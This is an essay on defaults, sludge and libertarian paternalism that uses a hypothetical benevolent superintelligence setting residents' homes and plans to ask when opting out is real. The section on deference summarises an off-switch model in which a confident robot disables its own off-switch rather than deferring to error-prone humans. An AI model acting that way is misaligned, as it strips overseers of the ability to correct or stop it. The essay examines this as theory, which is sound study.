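# Sludge, the cost of opting out, and when deference to a superintelligence's defaults is more than formal

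## Defaults, opting out, and formal and real deference

A default is what a person gets if they do nothing. A new phone has a ringtone before its owner picks one, and a worker who never returns the pension form still has a savings rate, often zero. The designer is the person, firm, state or AI system that sets the default and the steps needed to leave it. Behavioural economists call the designer a "choice architect".

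Defaults influence people without ordering them to do anything, so a designer who lets everyone reject the default can claim to have left their liberty intact. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein based libertarian paternalism on that claim. Their doctrine holds that institutions may steer people toward what is good for them if people can easily choose otherwise. The claim weakens as rejecting the default gets harder. People now call the friction that makes it harder "sludge" when it is excessive or unjustified. How much friction is compatible with liberty already matters for pension plans and software settings, and it would matter much more if the designer were a machine far more capable than the people living under its defaults.

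### Opt-in, opt-out and required choice

Some years ago, a change in US tax law let employees pay for workplace parking out of pre-tax income. The University of Chicago switched its employees to the new arrangement unless they told the payroll office otherwise. This is an opt-out design, in which the new arrangement is the default and a person has to act to leave it. Under an opt-in design, the university would have announced the change and asked anyone interested to return a form. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) use the example in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* because the two designs should in theory have produced the same result. As far as they could see, every employee was better off paying before tax, and returning a form takes almost no effort. But they suspected that under opt-in many professors, probably including themselves, would still not have returned it.

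A designer who dislikes both arrangements can require an active choice, making people say what they want. Sunstein's *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* (2014) gives the example of a company's health insurance. The company can enrol new staff automatically, let them sign up, or make an answer a condition of starting work. Even the last option needs a default, because some people will decline to answer and the company has to decide what happens to them. Australia has imposed civil penalties on people who do not vote, but more often the designer withholds something. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* imagines a state that refuses a driving licence to anyone who has not said whether they want to be on the electoral roll. The penalty or the missing licence is what a person gets for doing nothing, so it is a default by the definition above, though an unpleasant one that few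 people will accept.

Sunstein still thinks the distinction between defaults and active choosing is worth keeping, because requiring people to answer puts a different pressure on them than quietly enrolling them does. It also burdens those who would rather not choose, perhaps because they are busy, find the question painful, or doubt their own judgement. For them, Sunstein recommends "simplified active choosing", in which the designer asks whether they want to choose or would prefer the default.

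Anyone who must specify what happens to people who do nothing has set a default, whether or not they meant to influence anybody. Sunstein and Thaler point out that no law of nature requires a worker who files no pension form to save 0 percent. In one study they report, automatic enrolment raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%, although workers could decline under either rule. But the need to pick some default doesn't justify making it any particular level of difficulty to opt out, and the designer usually has a wide choice about that as well.

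Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* defines a nudge as a feature of a choice's design that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", as quoted in Harvard Law School's *Intelligent design*, though the definition gives no figure for "cheap". Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. In the blog post *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, Sunstein describes many of the book's proposals as "one-click paternalism", like a phone setting that the owner can change with a single click.

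### A benevolent superintelligence and its three defaults

A superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, according to a widely cited definition repeated in IEEE's *Hyper intelligence*. Suppose that a benevolent superintelligence runs the everyday administration of a country. It would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, defines a sovereign as an AI that acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives.

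This system assigns each resident a health plan, a place to live and a savings rate. It knows more than the residents do about medicine, housing and their likely future incomes, and it uses that knowledge on their behalf. A single line in the rulebook allows any resident to replace any assignment at any time, on request.

The example is artificial, but companies have begun to make relevant promises. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the approach to superintelligence must preserve individual agency and freedom. Whether the country just described would meet that standard depends on what a request involves, which the rulebook doesn't specify.

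### Deference in two directions

To defer is to let someone else's judgement settle a matter. Under a default that people may refuse, deference runs both ways.

The system defers to people by letting them refuse. Engineers already use "defer" in this sense. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), deferring to people means that users can take full control and that the automation follows their directions. Besides a manual override, the heuristics also include dialogue with the user and limits on the automation's undue influence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a similar idea mathematically. A human signals a preference, and a robot uses the signal to estimate what the human wants. The robot then acts, does nothing, or defers to the human, and the model treats a failure to defer as the robot disabling its own off-switch.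 The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human makes mistakes, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. In the running example, a superintelligence that was sure of each resident's interests, and knew that residents err, would therefore have no reason within this model to let them overrule it. The right to refuse would need some other support, such as a rule that binds the system even when it is confident.

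People defer to the system by leaving its defaults in place. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks when such trust is rational, though it concerns beliefs rather than housing. One answer is that a reliable system's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, since mixing in the judgement of someone less accurate can only lower the odds of being right. Lange rejects this, partly because users cannot see how an opaque system reached its verdict and may assume that it has already weighed everything they know. Lange argues instead that people should defer strongly by default but hold back when the question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. A resident who accepts the assigned health plan on these terms has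 exercised judgement, even though no one could observe her doing so.

But a resident who never thought about the plan has done nothing observable either. In his blog post, Sunstein calls this the "yeah, whatever" heuristic, in which people stay with a default even when changing it is ridiculously simple. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting, which fits the assigned home particularly well. A person *opts* when she confronts a large and perhaps irreversible change in her life and takes it up as her own, and *drifts* when inertia or procedure carries her into it. Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the outward signs of opting while people drift, even when they have plenty of options.

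Courts and regulators have already faced a smaller version of this problem. Website owners can signal that AI companies may not train on their pages, but in many cases the company that supplies the site's software or hosting has set the signal for them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) estimates that these vendor defaults make up 15% to 78% of all opt-outs. It is still unsettled whether the law should treat an untouched vendor default as the owner's own decision, and the status of a large part of the opt-outs depends on the answer.

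### Same rules, different freedom

Suppose the superintelligence has housed a resident three hundred kilometres from her ill father, and she wants to live near him. Two versions of her country have the same written rule, that any resident may replace any assignment at any time on request, and both grant every completed request. In the first, she says "I'd like to move to my father's town", and the system finds her a flat there. In the second, she must complete forty forms and wait a year, by which time her father may be dead.

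Both countries have formal deference, meaning the rules let everyone reject the default, however hard that is in practice. Real deference requires that people who want to opt out actually can, so that staying with the default is evidence of what they want. The country with the forms doesn't meet that requirement for this resident, and wouldn't for many others.

Acceptance figures can hide the failure. Suppose 20 of every 100 residents would rather live somewhere else. In the country where a one-sentence request is enough, perhaps 18 of them ask to leave, and 82 residents stay where the system put them. In the country where leaving takes forty forms and a year, perhaps 2 complete the process, and 98 stay. An inspector who read only the rulebook would find no difference between the countries, and one who looked only at the share of people who stay would rate the country with the forms higher.

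Economists have a model of how a right to decide comes apart from control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a boss who may always overrule a subordinate. The boss investigates the possible projects and learns their payoffs with probability *E*; the subordinate learns them with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, and the boss approves it for fear of choosing something worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her investigating, the boss can expect

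*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the boss is informed 10% of the time (*E* = 0.1) and the subordinate 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9), the subordinate effectively decides 81% of the time, even though the boss has given up none of her formal rights.

Here the resident takes the boss's place and the superintelligence takes the subordinate's. The system is nearly always informed and the resident seldom is, so she approves what it proposes. If the system is benevolent, α is close to 1 and she loses little by approving. But α does not appear in (1 − *E*)*e*, which measures the system's real authority, so a more benevolent system makes her lack of control less harmful without giving her more control.

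This model leaves out the difficulty of completing the forms. In the model, the boss has to put effort into finding out what she wants, but overruling then takes none. The resident with the ill father already knows what she wants, and the paperwork stops her anyway.

Even opting out with a spoken sentence is easy only if the resident knows that she may ask and what to ask for, and has a tolerable alternative. The easy version of the example assumes both conditions. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) raises the first in relation to present-day AI models. The median user gets the shipped defaults, because steering a model away from them requires knowing what to request, and people plausibly differ in how much they know about this. On the second, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut down an AI system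 and yet have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. A resident who could drop her health plan with a word would be in much the same position if her country had no other plan and no independent doctors.

Philosophers disagree about whether the resident facing forty forms has less freedom or is only less able to use the freedom she has. Isaiah Berlin held that a person too poor or too ignorant to use a legal right still has the liberty it confers, and John Rawls wrote that poverty affects the worth of liberty rather than liberty itself. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, replies that the poor lack freedom even if freedom means only the absence of interference by other people, because people without money are open to interference. By similar reasoning, the resident lacks freedom if officials would turn her away from the new flat until her paperwork cleared. Philippe Van Parijs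 includes opportunity in his definition of real freedom, which, as *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) explains, requires secure rights, self-ownership and the greatest possible opportunity for those who have least of it. The choice of word matters less here than it may seem, because Berlin thought the duty to supply the conditions for using liberty was separate but no less stringent, so on his view too the country with the forms lacks something of value.

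Opting out might take one sentence or forty forms, or something in between, such as a phone call, a fee, an afternoon of reading or a month's notice. How easy must it be before either kind of deference is more than formal? The answer may differ for the system's deference to residents and residents' deference to the system. If opting out takes an afternoon's work, a determined resident might still be quite able to refuse, so the system does defer to her. The same work might keep her half-interested neighbour in a home he never really accepted, so his deference to the system would be only formal.

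## What sludge is and how it differs from other friction

Friction is any effort, delay, confusion or unpleasantness that a person faces in pursuing an option. Examples include an afternoon of paperwork before leaving an assigned home and an extra click to confirm deleting a file, which few people mind. "Sludge" means the friction that people should object to, but behavioural scientists disagree about which friction that is.

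### Bad intentions or too much friction

Thaler introduced the term. His editorial in *Science*, *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), describes sludge as "nudging for evil", which makes wise decisions and prosocial activity harder. In an interview with Quartz, he said its two defining characteristics were "Friction and bad intentions" and gave the example of Ohio's efforts to remove people from the voting rolls if they skip a few elections.

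Thaler has also used the word more loosely. A University of Chicago article draws on his account of early US workplace pension plans, which many workers failed to join because enrolment was full of decisions and financial jargon. The article calls this sludge in effect, although the employers offered generous matching contributions and presumably wanted people to join. The 2021 edition of *Nudge* also defines sludge without mentioning intentions, as friction in a choice's design that makes it harder for people to get an outcome that would make them better off "by their own lights" (quoted in Frolov, 2026, *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions*).

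Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions" that make it hard for people to get what they want or do as they wish. Sludge is therefore always bad, though it need not be intended to harm. It must also involve friction. If a bank automatically enrols customers in costly overdraft protection, Sunstein classes that harmful default as a bad nudge, not sludge, because the customers met too little friction when they were enrolled.

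Sunstein has not kept to one definition. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein (2018) used the word for friction in general, which could be "for good or for bad". His 2021 book *Sludge* returned to something like this wider sense, and has a chapter on sludge that makes people better off. Newall (2022) complains in *What is sludge?* that this muddles the practical advice, since nobody can simply set out to remove sludge if some of it is good for people.

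Newall compares the definitions on two points, whether sludge must be bad and whether it must be friction. Thaler's editorial mentions Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme as an example, though that fraud did not rely on friction. Newall prefers the broader reading, in which sludge need not be friction, and supports it with an experiment on gambling websites. The sites let customers cap their own deposits, but did so through a menu of suggested limits that went up to £100,000 a month. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that originally advised the British government, replaced the menu with an empty box, the average limit people set fell by 40%. Newall would therefore define sludge as the mirror image of a nudge, covering any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment.

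That definition covers a real harm that Sunstein's misses. But a high suggested limit does not make a low one harder to enter, and someone asking whether people can leave a default needs a word for the obstacles to leaving. Sunstein's narrower definition suits that purpose better.

### Sludge as a cost

Mills (2020) drops the requirement that sludge be bad. As Newall explains it, a nudge lowers friction and a sludge raises it, so every nudge toward one option is also a sludge against the others. A supermarket that gives healthy food a more prominent shelf is also using sludge against crisps. Mills counts much more than paperwork as friction, sorting it into hedonic friction (disgust at the picture on a cigarette packet), social friction (other people's disapproval) and obscurant friction (anything that hides or confuses). The picture on the packet is sludge even for a smoker who welcomes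 it. Mills leaves the moral judgment to two other labels, calling a nudge or sludge "Pareto" if it raises the welfare of the person it affects and "rent-seeking" if it lowers it.

Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, start from an older idea in economics. Transaction costs are what people spend to make an exchange happen, over and above the cost of producing the thing exchanged. Sludge, by analogy, is "aspects of the choice architecture that lead to the experience of costs". The costs come in four kinds, which a resident leaving her assigned health plan might meet in this order:

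- search costs, in finding out what other plans exist;
- evaluation costs, in working out which of them is better;
- implementation costs, in completing the forms;
- psychological costs, such as stress or stigma, at any stage.

Because the costs depend on how people experience them, the same form can be much sludgier for a person with money worries than for someone without them. Shahab and Lades write that whether friction does more good than harm is irrelevant to whether it is sludge, and they leave that question to a separate cost-benefit analysis. Their text therefore doesn't support Newall's reading that they confine sludge to friction that blocks beneficial actions.

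Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, finds Sunstein's definition too vague to measure and builds the cost-benefit analysis into a test. Atzori adds a fifth category, red-tape costs, for rigid or redundant rules. A step in a procedure is sludge that an office should simplify, digitise or eliminate if

Δ(*TC* + *OC*) − Δ*E* > 0,

where Δ*TC* is the saving in transaction costs, Δ*OC* is the saving in opportunity costs (the value of what people could otherwise have done with their time), and Δ*E* is the loss in how well the procedure works. Suppose that dropping a signature would save applicants time worth £50,000 a year and let through errors worth £20,000. The difference is £30,000, so the signature is sludge. The hard part is the £20,000. Somebody has to put a price on errors and missed goals before subtracting them, and Atzori concedes that without controlled experiments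 the estimate may be speculative.

### Fees, burdens, red tape, ordeals and dark patterns

Sunstein does not count prices or bans as sludge, so the term covers neither the extra a traveller pays for a better seat nor a ban on smoking. Frolov objects that the fee for a visa is as much a part of getting one as the form, and would count both. Sunstein's definition is clearer, but it means that a default can be hard to leave without any sludge. A resident who had to pay a year's income to change homes would face no sludge in his sense, but she might be even less able to leave than the resident with forty forms.

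Researchers in public administration had their own terms for friction before "sludge", and *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!*, by Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan, is a guide meant to prevent confusion among them. *Administrative burden* is the difficulty people experience in dealing with government, including what they must learn, what they must do and how it makes them feel. Companies can create sludge but not administrative burden. Administrative burden also includes friction that is worth bearing, which Sunstein's definition of sludge excludes. According to Sunstein, Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015. All of that was administrative burden, but how much of it was sludge depends on what the paperwork achieved.

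Atzori quotes a 1993 definition of *red tape* as rules that stay in force and take effort to comply with but do nothing for their intended purpose. Such rules are clearly sludge, but so are useful rules that demand ten times the effort they need to.

An *ordeal* is a burden that someone imposes on purpose to ration a benefit. The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser defined it in 1982 as "the imposition of deadweight costs to qualify for a transfer". In *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, Moynihan describes the theory that people who don't really need a service will give up if the process is onerous enough, which leaves the service for those who do.

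*Dark patterns* are features of websites and apps that coerce, steer or deceive users into choices they did not intend. A cancellation process with nine screens is both a dark pattern and sludge. A pre-ticked box that signs users up for a mailing list is a dark pattern but involves little friction, since one click clears it.

### Four hard cases

Most of the usual examples of sludge, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel, fit all of the definitions, but the cases below fit only some of them.

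| Sludge defined as | Rebate form that the seller hopes nobody will send | Cooling-off period before divorce | Waiting period before buying a gun | Forty forms from a benevolent ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction with bad intentions | Yes | No, if lawmakers mean well | No, if lawmakers mean well | Never |
| Excessive or unjustified friction | Yes, unless the form does useful work | Only if it does more harm than good | Only if it does more harm than good | Yes, if the forms cost more than they achieve |
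| Any added friction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friction experienced as a cost | Yes, for those who feel the cost | Yes, for those who feel the cost | Yes, for those who feel the cost | Yes, for those who feel the cost |
| Anything that leaves people worse off by their own judgement | Yes, for those who miss the money | Only for spouses who regret the delay | Only for buyers who regret the delay | Yes, for residents who judge themselves worse off |

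Sunstein reports an experiment in which people put their chance of claiming a rebate within 30 days at about 80%, but only 31% claimed it. Reminders and telling people how few others had claimed made no difference. When the researchers dropped the requirement to print and sign a certification page, the rate rose to about 54%. A seller who added the page to reduce claims has produced sludge on any of the definitions. But another seller might copy the same page from a competitor without considering its effect, and its customers would lose just as much. A definition based on intention would not count the second seller's page as sludge. The definition based on experienced costs can miss customers who put the form in a drawer and forget it, because they may never experience a cost.

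Sunstein counts waiting periods before divorce among the nudges that promote deliberation, and thinks they can make sense for life-changing decisions. A month's delay may save a marriage after a bad quarrel, but it also keeps someone with a violent spouse married for another month. Whether the rule is excessive depends on the mix of couples it applies to and on whether it has exceptions. A law that let victims of violence skip the wait would keep most of the benefit and prevent the worst of the harm.

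Suppose a waiting period before an irreversible act imposes a burden *c* on each person, a fraction *p* of them would otherwise make a mistake that does harm *L*, and the wait prevents every such mistake. The wait is worth having if *pL* > *c*. If one person in 50 would make the mistake, the mistake must be more than 50 times as bad as the wait. Irreversible mistakes are often that bad, which is why waiting periods suit them. With gun purchases, much of *L* may fall on people other than the buyer, so a definition based only on the buyer's own judgement leaves out much of the reason for the rule.

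But waiting can also have irreversible effects. If the resident who wants to live near her ill father has to wait a year, she loses time with him that no later approval can restore. The wait would protect her from a hasty move, but she could undo that by moving back.

If sludge requires bad intentions, a ruler who has none cannot create it, no matter how many forms residents must fill out or how many residents give up, and even if the forms achieve nothing. On Sunstein's definition, a well-meaning ruler can still create sludge, depending on how much of a burden the forms impose and what they are for. Sunstein regards intentional sludge as morally worse, but adds that the inadvertent kind can be particularly harmful.

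Well-meaning officials often produce sludge. Paperwork piles up over the years, and experts do not notice steps that beginners cannot get through, which Shahab and Lades discuss as an "empathy gap". Atzori adds that each requirement burdens many citizens slightly, while removing it takes a concentrated effort by a few administrators, so procedures grow more easily than they shrink. A superintelligence might avoid these mistakes because it could predict where each resident would get stuck and easily rewrite the procedure.

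The system could still disagree with the residents about what counts as a benefit. Suppose it has calculated that the daughter will be healthier and richer if she stays where she is. It would then count every form that discourages her from moving as beneficial, and all forty forms as justified friction. She would consider them sludge, because she cares more about her father than about her health. A cost-benefit definition can therefore classify a benevolent ruler's friction as sludge only if someone other than the ruler decides how to measure costs and benefits. The phrase "by their own lights" in the 2021 definition leaves that decision to the people who face the friction.

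People can also mistake useful friction for sludge. Frolov points out that some benefits of a procedure arise only in the system as a whole or go to other people, so the person filling in the form cannot see them. A car manufacturer may experience a crash test as sludge while drivers rely on it. A resident's dislike of a form is some evidence that it is excessive, but her neighbours may benefit from it.

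### Sunstein's defences of friction

Sunstein gives four legitimate reasons for requiring extra effort from people. The effort can screen out ineligible people, curb people's impulses, protect their privacy, and ration something scarce. He concludes that in most cases these reasons are "more attractive in principle than in practice".

The eligibility defence involves a trade-off between excluding eligible people and including ineligible ones. Suppose that automatic enrolment would bring a benefit to 200,000 eligible people who would otherwise miss it, and also to 200,001 people who do not qualify. Counting errors alone, requiring forms would produce one fewer error. Sunstein thinks this count may be misleading if the extra recipients are poor and only just outside the rules, though he accepts that others will see any unlawful payment as a serious wrong.

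An agency can often avoid most of the trade-off by using information it already has. American school districts enrol a child for free meals without an application when they can already tell that the child qualifies. In the 2014–15 school year this reached more than 11 million children, about 91% of those eligible. The need to check eligibility is an even weaker reason for making it hard to opt out of a default, since a resident shouldn't have to qualify to refuse a health plan. The system needs to confirm that the request is hers, and perhaps that she understood it.

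Privacy can justify some paperwork. An agency that fills in a form for people must first collect their information, and Sunstein says that some people may reasonably prefer to fill in the form themselves. This justification doesn't apply when the designer already has the information. If a superintelligence knew a resident's income, diagnosis and family well enough to assign her a home, making her enter those details on a form would not protect her privacy.

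Self-control is the most durable of the four justifications for friction, because better information does not let a designer remove people's impulsiveness. Yet even a delay that is fully justified on this ground changes what we can infer from people staying. If residents had to confirm a request to leave their health plan ten days after making it, some would decide to stay and others would forget to confirm. The acceptance figures would count both groups as accepting the plan, even though the delay was not sludge.

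### Who gives up

If the rationing defence is right, hassle should drive away the people who need a benefit least, which economists can check. Suppose a benefit is worth $300 and claiming it takes ten hours in a queue. The queue costs $400 in time for a woman who could earn $40 an hour, so she stays away. It costs $100 for a man who earns $10 an hour, so he queues. The ordeal has worked as intended. Now replace the queue with a complicated form that takes her five hours and him fifty. The form costs her $200 and him $500, so only she applies.

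Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested the prediction on American disability benefits. The two main federal programmes require extensive paperwork and medical records, and local Social Security offices help applicants with them. The offices don't decide who is disabled, so when the government closed 118 of them, applying became harder but the medical standard stayed the same. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later, before and after each closing. This separates the effect of a closing from national trends if the timing of closings was effectively random, and they present evidence that it was.

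Applications in the affected areas fell by 10%, and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. If hassle had mainly deterred people with weak claims, the second figure would have been smaller than the first. Deshpande and Li measure targeting by the ratio

(1 + Δ*R*) / (1 + Δ*A*),

where Δ*R* and Δ*A* are the proportional changes in recipients and applicants. A ratio above 1 means that the remaining applicants are more deserving by the programme's own standard. Here it is 0.84/0.90, or about 0.93. In absolute terms, each postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 successful claims per quarter. About four in five of the missing applications would therefore have succeeded, compared with about half of applications in general.

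The closings most strongly deterred people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. The extra friction was small compared with forty forms and a year. Waits at neighbouring offices grew by about five minutes, processing times by about three days, and the drive to the nearest open office by ten minutes. Crowding at the neighbouring offices accounted for 54% of the fall in applications, the longer drive for only 4%, and other burdens of switching offices for the rest. The effects lasted at least two years.

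Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved, assuming the government's standard of disability is correct. If only the most severely disabled people deserve support, the closings did some good overall, because many of those who gave up had moderate conditions. So even with excellent data, whether the added friction was excessive depends partly on a judgement about who ought to receive the benefit.

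Other field experiments have supported the rationing defence. Deshpande and Li cite one in Indonesia in which researchers required households to apply for a welfare programme in person instead of enrolling them automatically. The requirement mostly screened out households with higher incomes. In another, American researchers helped people enrol in food assistance if they were probably eligible. Those who joined as a result were healthier and qualified for smaller payments than existing recipients, so the hassle of enrolling had been keeping out less needy people.

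These results are compatible, since a trip to an office and a file of medical evidence are different obstacles and stop different people. All three studies concern people trying to get into a programme, so they bear on leaving a default only by analogy. Still, they give a reason to doubt that friction on the way out would hold back only residents who hardly cared. A long queue might well stop mainly those residents, along with people who could not spare the time. But if leaving required forty forms, many of the people still in their assigned homes could be those who find forms hardest, including some who badly wanted to go.

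## The claim that a cheap opt-out preserves freedom

Libertarians prize freedom of choice, and many of them think of paternalism as overriding it. In their 2003 article, Sunstein and Thaler use "paternalism" more broadly. They call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make those people better off, whether or not it forces anyone. The libertarian part is that people may opt out. Their argument that a designer can do both at once goes roughly like this:

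1. Someone has to set a default, and it will influence what people choose.
2. Setting a default doesn't remove any option.
3. People can leave the default cheaply.
4. A designer can therefore steer people toward what is good for them and still preserve their freedom of choice.

Their main illustration is a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put the food she thinks best for them first, arrange the food at random, or try to make her customers as obese as possible. She could also give people what they would choose on their own, as many opponents of paternalism would advise. But if people's choices depend on the order of the food, there may be no such choice to discover. Whatever order she picks, she removes no option, and customers can still reach past the fruit for the cake with almost no effort.

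Giving people the facts and leaving them alone doesn't avoid the problem either. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which members of a pension plan imagined dividing their money between a stock fund and a bond fund. Members who saw the range of yearly returns put about 40% into stocks, while those who saw thirty-year returns simulated from the same yearly figures put in 90%.

### Is steering unavoidable?

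A nudge is a deliberate attempt to steer people, and designers can sometimes refrain from that, even though every choice must be presented in some form. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, trace this objection to several earlier critics, including the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) and Grüne-Yanoff (2012). On some ethical views, influencing someone on purpose is more troubling than the same influence when nobody intended it. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff add that a neutral presentation is sometimes possible. For instance, a doctor could tell a patient that five years after an operation, 90 of every 100 people are alive and 10 are dead, instead of giving only one figure.

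A designer who has to pick some default need not pick the one that is best for people's welfare. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell disputes Sunstein and Thaler's view in *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron* (2005), partly over whether encouraging more choice can conflict with encouraging better choice. A designer who cared mainly about the amount of choice could use whichever default people find easiest to notice and change, even if another would leave them richer. A critic in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* complains that Sunstein and Thaler discourage this kind of thinking. They urge readers to ask how to choose among the available influences rather than whether to be paternalistic, and people tend to accept a question as it is first put to them.

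Sunstein and Thaler have a good answer to the point about intentions. Once the cafeteria director knows that order matters, arranging the food at random is also a decision, and it is hard to see what her customers gain if she ignores what she knows. They are also right that defaults are unavoidable, since something has to happen to people who do nothing. But "paternalism is inevitable" is a stronger claim, because designers who can't avoid influencing people can still decide what to aim for. As Barton and Grüne-Yanoff put it, the direction of a nudge needs its own justification.

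### Options and autonomy

Hausman and Welch largely accept that a default removes no option. In a passage reproduced in Social Science International's *Daniel Hausman*, they write that people's freedom, in the sense of which alternatives they can choose, is "virtually unaffected". They think defaults instead threaten autonomy, meaning people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. A designer reduces that control by pushing people toward an option through means other than rational persuasion.

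In *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Collins quotes a comparison between a driver who resents her seat belt but wears it because she has to and a man who brushes his teeth under the influence of a subliminal message. The driver has worse options than she would like but weighs them and decides for herself, while the man has all his options but doesn't really decide. If autonomy is what matters, an open threat can therefore be less objectionable than a hidden influence that takes no effort to resist. Few defaults are as hidden as a subliminal message, but many people never notice the defaults that apply to them.

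Sunstein and Thaler reply that the right to opt out adequately protects autonomy. In an early draft, they add that it would be "fanatical", in the settings they discuss, to let freedom of choice override every other consideration. According to Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, Sunstein has since argued that good defaults can even increase autonomy by letting people spend their limited time on the decisions they care about.

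An opt-out protects only the people who consider using it. Sunstein and Thaler think that many workers treat a default as advice from someone sensible, or have no settled preference that could conflict with it. Someone who wants a pension plan only because it was the default has no reason to opt out, however easy that is. When such people stay in, we can't tell whether the designer guessed their wishes correctly, because the designer helped to create those wishes.

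### How much leaving costs

Sunstein and Thaler also discuss designs that they say are "beyond the inevitable". The cafeteria director could move the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up again after the meal. An employer could enrol staff in a pension plan and let them leave only after a waiting period and perhaps a consultation with an adviser. Since this extra friction is avoidable, Sunstein and Thaler have to defend it on other grounds, and they say it helps people with poor self-control. To keep the cafeteria libertarian, they suggest two lines, one with all the food and another with less unhealthy food, so that diners can decide how much temptation to face.

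Sunstein and Thaler concede that no sharp line separates libertarian paternalism from the ordinary sort, because the difference depends on the cost of choosing otherwise, which lies on a continuum. A designer who is especially keen on free choice (a *libertarian* paternalist) will make it relatively costless to refuse, while one who is especially confident about what is good for people (a libertarian *paternalist*) will be willing to impose real costs on those who refuse. By this account, more confident designers make their defaults harder to leave. A superintelligence that could predict a resident's health decades ahead would have better grounds for confidence than any employer.

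The continuum extends to laws that don't permit an opt-out at all. If the police enforce a seat belt law with a large fine, Sunstein and Thaler call the law non-libertarian, even though a determined driver can still go without a belt and pay. They add that the law approaches libertarianism as the expected fine approaches zero. The expected fine is the chance of being caught multiplied by the amount. If the police catch one unbelted trip in 200 and the fine is £100, going without a belt costs an average of 50p a trip. If they stop enforcing the law, it costs nothing, although the statute still forbids it.

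The unenforced seat-belt law is the reverse of the country with forty forms, because it forbids something drivers can do freely. In both cases, the practical burden on people is a better guide to their freedom than the written rule. But the expected fine leaves out part of that burden. Even if the fine averages 50p, a driver who gets caught may not have the £100 to pay it, and many people obey a law simply because it is the law. Even when unenforced, a seat-belt law isn't a nudge under the 2008 definition, because it forbids an option.

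The continuum also weakens one of their replies to critics. Some opponents fear a slippery slope from default savings rates to outright bans, and the critic in Cato Unbound points out that smoking bans spread from aeroplanes to bars and restaurants. Sunstein and Thaler answer that the slope can't be steep as long as people can easily avoid each intervention. That is a good reply if opting out stays easy, but opting out can gradually get harder, with a form added one year and a waiting period the next, and a continuum has no obvious stopping point.

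### Five grades of paternalism

Sunstein and Thaler sort interventions into five grades.

| Grade | What the designer does | Example | What refusing involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal paternalism | Sets a default in order to influence people | Automatic enrolment in a pension plan | Little or nothing |
| Required active choice | Makes people say what they want | Asking everyone who applies for a driving licence whether they will donate their organs | Nothing to refuse, but people have to decide |
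| Procedural constraints | Adds steps to leaving the default | Retiring American workers giving up age-discrimination claims | Written advice to see a lawyer, at least 21 days to consider and at least 7 to change one's mind |
| Substantive constraints | Sets the terms on which people may leave | Workers giving up protection against dismissal without good cause, under a model American statute | The employer must promise severance pay of a month's salary for each year worked |
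| Heavy costs | Penalises people who refuse | A law requiring motorcycle helmets | Risking the penalty |

Paternalism generally becomes more severe down the table, but the grades reflect the kind of burden, not its size. A one-penny exit fee would be a substantive constraint. Forty forms and a year's wait would be a procedural constraint, and so belong to a milder grade, though hardly anyone would prefer them to paying the penny. Sunstein and Thaler partly recognise this problem. They say that procedural constraints become more aggressive as they become more burdensome, and that heavy burdens of either kind bring a designer close to non-libertarian paternalism.

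It also matters who bears the burden of opting out and who would profit from it. In both employment examples, the default is a legal protection that an employer may want the worker to give up. The 21 days give her time to resist pressure to sign, and the employer bears the cost of the severance pay. American overtime law, another of their examples, similarly lets employees work more than forty hours a week only if the employer pays one and a half times the normal rate. Making a default harder to leave is easier to defend when it protects a person from someone who would profit from her leaving. A resident who wants to give up her assigned home usually has no one like that urging her on, and she has to deal with all the forms herself.

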